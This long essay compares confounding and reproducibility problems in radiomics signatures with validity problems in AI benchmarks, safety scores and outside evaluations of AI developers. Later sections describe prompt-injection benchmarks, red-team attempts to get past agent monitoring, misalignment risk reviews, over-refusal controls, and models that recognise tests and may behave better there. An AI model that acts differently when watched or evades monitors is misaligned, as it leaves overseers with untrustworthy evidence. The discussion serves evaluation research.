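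If qᵢ is the share of runs at level i, the formula becomes R × Σ qᵢ². R is a count that grows with the tumour, and Σ qᵢ² describes how the runs are spread over the grey levels. Tumour volumes can differ several hundredfold, so R dominates the feature's variation between patients. Suppose that, between patients, the logarithm of R has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the logarithm of Σ qᵢ² has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two are independent, the correlation between the logarithms of the feature and of R is 1.5/√(1.5² + 0.3²), or 0.98. Shuffling changes R by breaking long runs into short ones, but this happens in large and small tumours alike and mostly preserves their ranking by R.

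Selecting stable features made the problem worse. A feature's ICC rises when patients differ more from one another, and few things differ between patients as much as tumour volume. In the same example, suppose repeat measurements of the texture factor have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Its ICC is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.69, which many analysts would reject. If repeat measurements of R have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC of the whole feature is 2.34/(2.34 + 0.05) = 0.98. Multiplying a less repeatable texture measure by something close to volume therefore produces a feature with a very high ICC. Aerts and colleagues also selected features for prognosis, and volume predicts survival, so features that correlated with volume had an advantage in both selections.

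This also explains why the signature worked at so many hospitals. Volume changes much less with the scanner than texture does. When Welch and colleagues corrected the features for volume, the features correlated less with volume and predicted survival less well.

### What the signature adds to volume

Putz and Fietkau think Welch and colleagues went slightly too far in calling the signature only a stand-in for volume. Aerts and colleagues had compared it with volume in 2014, and adding the signature to volume improved the C-index in all three outside datasets:

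| Outside dataset | Volume alone | Volume and signature |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Head and neck cancer, first group | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Head and neck cancer, second group | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Welch and colleagues also used different software, which will have changed the feature values, and a different group of head and neck patients, so their result does not invalidate the original comparison. But gains of 0.01 to 0.03 are far smaller than one would expect from the original C-index of 0.65 to 0.69, and they could come from something other than texture. The fourth feature, compactness, correlated only weakly with volume (−0.38) and predicted survival independently of it. Compactness is 36πV²/A³, where V is volume and A is surface area, so it is 1 for a sphere of any size and lower for irregular shapes.

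Even compactness may partly measure something doctors already record. Sphericity is the cube root of this compactness, so it ranks tumours in the same order. *Tumour shape features* (Davey, Van Herk and colleagues, 2019) found that sphericity correlated with tumour volume, cancer stage and the radiation dose to the lungs. If a doctor includes affected lymph nodes in the outline, the shape becomes more irregular, so low sphericity can simply mean that the cancer has spread to the nodes. In patients without affected nodes, the link between sphericity and survival was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088), though a real link is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

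### Signatures that pass a volume test

Volume does not explain every radiomics result. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature*, started with 1,160 features from 183 kidney cancer patients. They removed redundant features, then those that depended on slice thickness, and finally those whose correlation with tumour size was above 0.7 or below −0.7. The remaining features still divided the patients into two groups with different survival. At any given time, patients in the worse group were about three times as likely to die of the cancer, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 5.7.

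Lu and colleagues describe this final signature as independent of size, but filtering individual features cannot guarantee that. Suppose ten features each have a correlation of 0.6 with size and are otherwise unrelated. All ten pass the filter, but their average has a correlation of 0.6/√(0.36 + 0.64/10) = 0.92 with size, because averaging reduces the variation they don't share. An analyst therefore has to check how strongly the finished signature correlates with size, in addition to checking each feature.

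Some study designs largely prevent volume from influencing the results. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) used spherical regions of the liver with a fixed radius of 1.5 centimetres, so volume hardly varied between patients. Models given only the volume had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.60, and the researchers concluded that volume did not strongly influence their main results.

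Analysts can also run the shuffle test before they build a model. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) describes such a procedure for MRI scans of a test object. The team shuffled the voxels and flagged every feature whose values still agreed with the originals (ICC above 0.9). They recommended excluding from later models any flagged feature that also had a correlation above 0.8 with a shape feature.

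More recently, Hashim, Jalal and colleagues (2026) built a glioma score from six radiomic features at one hospital and applied it unchanged to 581 patients at another (*Radiomics Outperforms Conventional Tumor Volume in Prognostic Stratification Across Independent Glioma Cohorts*). The score had a C-index of 0.565, compared with 0.504 for tumor volume, and still predicted survival in a model that also included volume.

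The score therefore captured more than tumour volume, but beating volume meant little here because volume was no better than guessing. A good baseline is the best simple predictor of the outcome, and for glioma a stronger one than volume was the clinical information doctors already had, such as the patient's age and the tumour's genetics. Adding the score to that information raised the C-index from 0.626 to 0.632, which means six more correctly ordered pairs of patients in every thousand. The dataset also contained only patients who had died, so the result may not hold for an ordinary group of patients.

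### Agents that do nothing

Welch and colleagues combined two checks that work in any field. The first is a simple baseline, which shows whether a much cruder measure scores as well. The second is a negative control, which repeats the test after removing the supposed signal and should make the score collapse. More replications cannot replace either check, because every hospital will confirm the result if they are all measuring volume under another name.

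The simplest baseline for an AI agent is one that does nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported that an agent giving empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests how agents handle customers' requests. Some requests break the airline's rules, so the correct outcome is an unchanged booking database, and an empty answer also leaves the database unchanged. A reader would assume that an agent scoring 40% can handle two-fifths of customers, although an agent with no abilities would score almost as much.

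The grader could require an agent that refuses a request to tell the customer why. At the least, a developer could publish the do-nothing score next to the model's own. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be unfair, because a good agent that recognises a forbidden request deserves the credit.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on a test that measures only safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that 24 report safety without measuring usefulness. An agent can do well on these because it is careful, because it refuses everything, or because it lacks the skill to complete a harmful task. Researchers call the last case "security by incompetence", and this kind of safety would disappear as soon as the agent became more capable.

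Some AI tests already work as negative controls. Liang and colleagues withheld the project files that models should need to locate a bug, and the best model still usually named the right file. XSTest is a similar control for refusals. It includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and a model that refuses them is probably reacting to the words. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts is good evidence of judgement only if the same model answers the harmless ones.

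### Safety scores that follow capability

For AI safety benchmarks, the closest counterpart to tumour volume is general capability. A larger model trained on more data tends to do better on most tests, including those described as measuring safety or alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests, such as MMLU and school arithmetic. They then gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the ability scores. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the scores on each safety benchmark.

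Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment with human preferences. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the two alignment tests were about as close to general capability as another ability test would be. Correlations with the amount of computing used in training were almost the same as those with capability. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

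These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. With that many, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Such a wide range raises the correlation, just as including very different tumours raises an ICC. The correlation could be much weaker among leading models of similar ability.

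A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Tumour volume does predict survival, and a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. The mistake is to credit texture for a prediction that volume explains, or safety training for an improvement that capability explains. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

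Later work on agents suggests that capability can also lower a safety score. Li and colleagues cite several benchmarks on which more capable agents were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. They recommend reporting how scores on new benchmarks correlate with capability. They also recommend comparing the safety of equally useful models, which is like testing a radiomics signature among tumours of equal volume.

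### From harm to a refusal rate

Reviews of AI benchmarks have found that many do not establish what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. The paper advises benchmark designers to define the phenomenon first, and then to check that the items measure only that.

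*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only known risks, and 79% rely mainly on pass and failure rates. Only 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. The team classified the benchmarks by hand and treats these figures as indications of a trend.

A safety score is two steps removed from actual harm. A benchmark designer turns an abstract harm into a list of prompts, then reduces the model's answers to a number such as a refusal rate. Yu and colleagues call this a proxy of a proxy. Nobody has measured how the score relates to harm, so an improvement in the score may not mean a proportional reduction in harm.

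One paper proposes multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 0.05% of requests related to self-harm and 5.9% were for sexual content. By the formula, out of 100,000 requests of all kinds, the model would wrongly comply with about one related to self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, but it does not follow from the stated rates.) One bad answer about self-harm can be far worse than one about sexual content, so these counts alone don't show which category matters more. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale.

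### Four agent-safety benchmarks and their rankings

If several tests measure safety, they should rank models in a similar order. Li and colleagues checked this with twelve models and four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out a harmful task requested by the user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure vulnerability to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks rules to reach a target. The table shows the share of unsafe results for six of the models.

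| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To summarise the agreement, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W. Each benchmark ranks the models, and the ranks of each model are added up. Without ties, the formula is

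W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

for m benchmarks and n models, where S is the sum of the squared differences between the models' rank totals and the average total. If all benchmarks agree, W is 1. If every model ends up with the same total, W is 0. Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, and a p-value of 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there is no sign of agreement.

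The tests may all be valid even though they rank models differently. Obeying a harmful user, falling for a hidden instruction and cheating to reach a target are different failures, and a model can be prone to one without the others. A blood test for diabetes and an eye test also rank patients differently. Li and colleagues say that the benchmarks may measure independent aspects of safety. If they do, it would be a mistake to call a model "the safest" based on only one of them.

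Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent are meant to measure the same risk, so comparing their results is a better test of validity. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent. Part of this gap could arise because the models resist InjecAgent's attacks but not AgentDojo's. InjecAgent also cannot rank ten of the 11 models against each other, because none of the ten ever failed. With only 50 trials per model, each could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

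Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% scores to highly capable agents following all instructions, including an attacker's. They also note that the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's task environments, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92, but those correlations would be just as high if the scale were reversed. They calculated the attack rate as one minus the benchmark's "security" score, which would reverse the results if that score already counted successful attacks.

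The conclusion depends on the direction of this one column. Recalculating W from the rounded scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still no better than chance. Reversing only the AgentDojo ranking raises W to about 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. The benchmarks would then agree moderately well, and the main finding would no longer hold. Reading a few dozen transcripts of the attacks would show which direction is right. Until then, the low W is only weak evidence for either bad tests or independent risks.

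### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The choice of proxy matters even more if governments or companies base rules on it. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

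Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring it requires no judge or answer key, and it changes smoothly, whereas scores on many benchmarks jump from near zero to near perfect.

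Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That training rewards success at tasks, so it can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

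A change of harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost ten points, but it would not have changed the model's perplexity on a fixed text. A developer could game perplexity, though, by flattening the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. Its perplexity on that word is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Flattening the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the perplexity to about 1.7, which makes the model look less capable even though it still prefers the same word. An independent evaluator with access to the model's internals might detect this trick but might miss subtler ones.

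Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, as volume is for tumours. To justify a limit on perplexity, its supporters would have to show that models with equal perplexity have similar abilities, even if they have had different amounts of reinforcement learning. If their abilities differ greatly, the limit would not restrict the capability it was meant to control.

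## Whether anyone else can rerun or check the result

Welch and colleagues could find out what the Aerts signature measured because they had its list of features and the patients' scans and tumour outlines. They refitted the model, shuffled the voxels and compared the result with tumour volume. An outsider can't do this for most published signatures, because the papers leave out something needed to calculate a patient's score.

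### Five things a second hospital needs

Corti, Cavalieri and colleagues (2024), in *MRI radiomics in head and neck cancer from reproducibility to combined approaches*, tried to apply other teams' signatures to their own patients. They found 21 papers on MRI signatures that predict survival in head and neck cancer. To calculate such a signature and divide patients into high and low risk, a second team needs five details. Only one of the 21 papers gave all of them, and Corti was its first author. Seven papers gave at least the features and their weights:

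| Detail | Papers that gave it, out of these seven |
|---|---|
| List of features | 7 |
| Weight of each feature | 7 |
| Preprocessing of the image | 5 |
| Normalisation of the features | 3 |
| Cut-off between high and low risk | 2 |

Normalisation is easy to overlook. Many analysts convert each feature to a z-score, (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the original patients. Suppose contrast at Anna's hospital has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The term 0.1C in her signature becomes 0.8 + 0.4z. A second hospital treats more advanced cancers, with a mean contrast of 12. If the paper doesn't give μ and σ, this hospital has to use its own. A patient there with a contrast of 12 and a volume of 30 should have a z of 1 and a risk of 52%. The hospital instead calculates a z of 0 and a risk of 43%, the same as Anna's, because the normalisation has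 removed a real difference in disease.

Corti and colleagues filled such gaps with the software's default settings, z-scores calculated from their own patients and the median score as the cut-off. For one signature with unknown preprocessing, they tried several possibilities. Depending on the choice, patients in the high-risk group were between 1.22 and 2.62 times as likely to die at any given time as those in the low-risk group. The C-index varied much less, from 0.61 to 0.64. Only 12 of the 58 patients had died, so a few patients crossing the cut-off could change the hazard ratio considerably.

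The fully reported signature did best, with a C-index of 0.74, while the other six scored between 0.59 and 0.63. Corti and colleagues think their guesses probably affected the results of those six. But the best signature had other advantages. It was designed for mouth cancers, which 49 of the 58 patients had. The test patients also came from the same research project as some of its training patients, although the team made sure the two groups did not overlap.

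The rerun also showed that several signatures ranked patients similarly, with correlations of up to 0.90. Corti and colleagues conclude that the signatures describe similar properties of the tumour, mainly its texture. But the signatures may agree largely because they all reflect tumour size. Of the two signatures with the correlation of 0.90, one contains a tumour diameter and the other contains tumour volume. A third signature includes energy, which grows with the number of voxels. Comparing the signatures with volume alone would test this explanation. Readers can raise this objection only because the seven papers published their features.

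Incomplete reporting extends beyond MRI and head and neck cancer. Thomas, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Radiomics*, cite a 2018 review in which 7 of 41 studies described every step of image acquisition, preprocessing and feature extraction. In their own experiment with two different programs, 29 of 43 features ranked lung cancer patients consistently when the binning method changed. For the other 14, a reader who doesn't know the settings may be unable to reproduce even the order of the patients.

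### Data and code

The simplest way to make an analysis repeatable is to publish the data and code. Pozzi and colleagues cite an audit of 257 radiomics studies in leading radiology journals. Sixteen (6%) shared their data or used public data, 20 (8%) shared code, and seven (3%) did both. Another audit, of AI research in radiology and nuclear medicine, found that researchers had made only one of 161 private datasets available.

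Privacy law is a good reason not to publish patients' scans, but it doesn't explain why code or a signature's weights and cut-off are missing, since these need not contain any patient data. With the weights and cut-off, a second hospital can test the signature on its own patients. To look for errors in the original analysis, such as selecting features before splitting the data, it needs the original code and data or a very detailed description.

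Journals rarely retract radiomics papers. Pozzi and colleagues cite a search by Demircioğlu that found 93 retractions, about 6.7 per 10,000 publications, apparently none of them from a major radiology or oncology journal. This rate is similar to or lower than the rates in several other biomedical fields. Few outsiders have the material needed to find serious errors, so the low retraction rate is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

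### Quality scores and checklists

The Radiomics Quality Score (RQS), which Lambin and colleagues published in 2017, is the oldest widely used tool for improving radiomics papers. It awards up to 36 points across 16 items. A prospective study registered in a trial database gets 7 points, and validation on several outside datasets gets 5, while a study without any validation loses 5. Suppose Anna's hospital documented its scan settings (1 point), reduced the number of features (3), reported an AUC with a confidence interval (1) and validated the signature on its own patients (2). Its study would get 7 points, or 19% of the maximum.

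Open data and code earn at most 4 of the 36 points in the Radiomics Quality Score, so a study could score 89% without giving anyone the means to rerun it.

CLEAR, a 58-item checklist from 2023, covers reporting, including whether a paper states how the researchers outlined the tumour, preprocessed the image and divided the patients. METRICS, from 2024, rates the quality of the methods with 30 items that a panel of experts weighted by importance, and it leaves out items that do not apply to a study. The difference matters because a paper can clearly report a bad method, such as selecting features on all patients before the split. RQS 2.0, a revision of the original score, adds "readiness levels" that show how far a signature has progressed towards clinical use.

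Scores have been low but are improving. Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of 1,574 papers with a median RQS of 31%, about 11 points out of 36, and a strong upward trend. Another synthesis of 3,258 ratings found a mean of 26%, with only 7% of the ratings reaching half the maximum. Audits with METRICS gave 52% for prostate MRI, 54.5% for heart scans and 57% for glioma. The two tools count different things, so the higher METRICS scores don't show that those papers were better.

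Few researchers report using checklists or quality scores. According to Pozzi and colleagues, only 2% of eligible papers have adopted the CLEAR checklist. In a sample of 117 radiomics papers, only seven mentioned any checklist or quality score.

### Whether incentives are the obstacle

Pozzi and colleagues argue that radiomics already has the standards it needs and that the problem is how science rewards researchers. They cite a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which researchers' careers depend on how much they publish. Methods that quickly produce publishable results spread even if they are unreliable, because the researchers who use them are more successful and others learn their methods. This can happen without anyone cheating. The model shows that incentives could have this effect, but it doesn't measure how much they matter in radiomics.

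The low scores are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because most of the audited papers predate the newer standards. The seven signatures that Corti and colleagues could calculate date from 2021 to 2023, so their developers had little or no chance to use CLEAR. RQS scores have also trended upward, as one would expect if standards help, although general progress in the field could also explain the rise.

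But missing standards can't explain everything. Under TRIPOD, a 2015 guideline for medical prediction models of every kind, researchers were already supposed to publish the full model with all its coefficients. This is the most basic requirement, yet 14 of the 21 papers that Corti and colleagues found from 2015 onward did not give both the features and the weights. They also cite an audit in which 77 cancer studies followed an average of 57.8% of TRIPOD's items.

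Another possible obstacle is effort, since many clinical researchers don't program. *Medical Image Analysis with Machine Learning (MEDiml)* (Ait Lhaj Loutfi, Provost and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets researchers build an analysis on screen by connecting blocks, then export it as executable code. Tools like this should noticeably increase code sharing if effort is the main obstacle. But if the main obstacle is incentives, most researchers still won't publish the exported file until a journal or funder requires it. Comparing how many papers share code before and after a journal introduces such a rule would be a more direct test than another audit of quality scores.

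### What AI benchmark papers disclose

AI evaluators rarely have to protect patients' privacy, but they also leave out details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still did not know which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, and the official harness's version label had changed in the meantime.

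They then checked twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code for five kinds of information:

| Field | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Its version, the items used and the version of the grader |
| Harness | The software, prompt, tools, limits and computing environment |
| Model settings | The exact model, sampling settings, date and number of attempts |
| Cost | The amount of text processed, tool calls, time and money |
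| Failures | How many attempts failed for each reason |

Each field was scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older static benchmarks, such as MMLU, averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. Without it, a reader may not be able to tell whether a model solved a task in one attempt or the evaluator picked the best of a thousand.

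None of the eight fully identified the computing environment either. Some gave a name and version label, but the same label can later refer to different software. A digest, which is a code calculated from the files, changes whenever the files change, so it shows whether two teams used the same environment. The date also matters because a company can connect the same model name to a new model without telling users.

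The audit is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. Some scores depended on judgement. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received 0 for its harness because it tested models directly, without an agent loop. Moghadasi and Ghaderi concede that another auditor might have marked this field "not applicable" and left it out of the average, which would have raised the paper's score by a quarter. The comparison with static benchmarks also isn't quite fair, because an agent's harness has many more details to disclose. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, not the announcements in which companies report their latest scores.

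A full description would let others rerun a test, but they would also need to know what its score is meant to estimate. The US standards agency, NIST, addressed this in its February 2026 report NIST AI 800-3, summarised in NIST's *New Report*. The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Only the margin of error for generalized accuracy has to include what Wang calls data noise. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a claim that one model beats another can depend on which measure the evaluator means.

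NIST also demonstrates a statistical method called a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, this assumes

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that a model solves a question, a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. Evaluators estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, this often gave narrower margins of error than a simple average, but only if the assumptions hold.

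The estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with which questions the models tended to get wrong. On each of two reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their success varied more between questions on one task and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the other. The average alone does not show this difference, so NIST asks evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions.

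### Safety claims and outside reviewers

Safety evaluations have even less agreed structure. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks is meant for voluntary use and covers language-model testing in general. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify cleanly. A checklist like CLEAR would help only after developers agree on what a safety claim must contain.

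Some companies let outsiders examine their claims. This is the closest equivalent to external validation in radiomics, although the outsiders often have much less to work with than a second hospital would. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has done much of this work. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

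Reviewing a company's written argument is a different kind of check. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering February to July, sets out eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment which Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

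Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion could therefore be right for July's models but wrong for more capable ones, even if Anthropic repeats the same tests and gets the same results.

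The reviewers based their review only on the internal version of the report and did not repeat Anthropic's tests, so their work was closer to peer review than to external validation. Still, they saw examples that the public version left out, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR does not always agree with the company it reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic then planned changes, which METR assessed in an updated review.

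### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

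Three of METR's publications on Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much the terms can differ:

| Publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Ten working days of access to the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
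| Assessment of AI research, November | The internal risk report and extensive private data | Could redact any non-public information |

METR (2026) did the September evaluation without payment and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it. METR made small changes to the October review in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR had the best access for its November assessment, but readers can check little of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended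 on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Another expert might interpret the same evidence differently, but can't without seeing it.

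Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, had argued in September that outsiders should not have to rely on an evaluator's judgement in this way. They may have to trust that the evaluator is not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. That would also let them recognise an evaluator that is careless or too friendly to the company. Cotra acknowledges that some secrecy is unavoidable and that METR did not publish its prompts or code after investigating an incident at OpenAI.

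Anthropic's reason for the redactions is stronger than any reason for withholding a signature's weights. Details of how a company speeds up its AI research could help competitors build dangerous systems sooner, whereas publishing a cut-off for head and neck cancer harms nobody. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell which purpose each redaction serves.

In some checks, outsiders produce new evidence instead of reinterpreting the company's own. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and in October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities each time. This is much closer to testing a radiomics signature at another hospital, because the outsiders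 chose attacks that the developers had not used to build the system.

Where the evidence has to stay secret, a company could let a second evaluator examine it without knowing the first one's conclusions, and publish both verdicts. If the verdicts differed, readers would learn how much they depend on judgement without seeing confidential details. OpenAI already has four outside organisations that could do this, but only if their agreed scopes overlap.

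## How an AI model differs from a tumour as a thing to measure

If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, two evaluators who see all the evidence can both be wrong. A tumour cannot recognise a scan, so if two scans taken on the same afternoon differ, the cause lies in how the hospital produced or processed the images. Blood pressure is a closer medical comparison, because in many people it rises when a doctor measures it. Ten readings at the clinic then give a precise average that is too high, so doctors ask patients to measure it at home. Two other differences are that developers replace a model every few months and that retesting a model costs far less than retesting a patient.

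### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind it was reading. The AUC, here the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones.

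The share of tests a model would correctly identify in practice also depends on how often it mislabels real users as tests. If the ratings for tests and for real users follow normal curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.89 that mislabels 5% of real users would identify 54% of tests. With an AUC of 0.76, it would identify 26%.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because they asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model may not consider this unprompted. In a comparison of six models, the models mistook a real coding session for a test in about half of their answers. A model that suspects tests everywhere may behave as carefully with real users as it does in tests, which would make its test results more trustworthy.

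The model that produced a session affects this measurement, much as the scanner does in radiomics. All six models rated sessions produced by Claude as less test-like than those produced by GPT or Gemini. Which model produced a session explained 11% of the variance, enough to change the ranking. The team based its correction on ComBat, treating each combination of model family and conversation type as a batch. Because some batches are small, the corrected value makes up only a tenth of the final score.

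Other methods also detect evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUC above 0.7 for all six. Developers also report evaluation awareness in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that the model's explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of the test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the card gives little information about whether this awareness made the model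 behave better or worse, or by how much.

### An error that more items cannot reduce

Suppose a model fails in a share p of real uses, and equally often in tests it does not recognise. It recognises a share r of the test items and fails on a share q of those. Its expected failure rate in the test is

(1 − r)p + rq

If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, this rate is too low by r(p − q). With p = 1%, q = 0 and r = 0.54, the expected result is 0.46%, less than half the true rate. On 100,000 items, the 95% margin of error would be only 0.04 points. Adding items would narrow that margin but would not reduce the bias, because r(p − q) does not depend on the number of items.

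A lenient judge causes the same kind of error, but an evaluator can replace the judge. Here the error comes from the model under test, which the evaluator can't replace.

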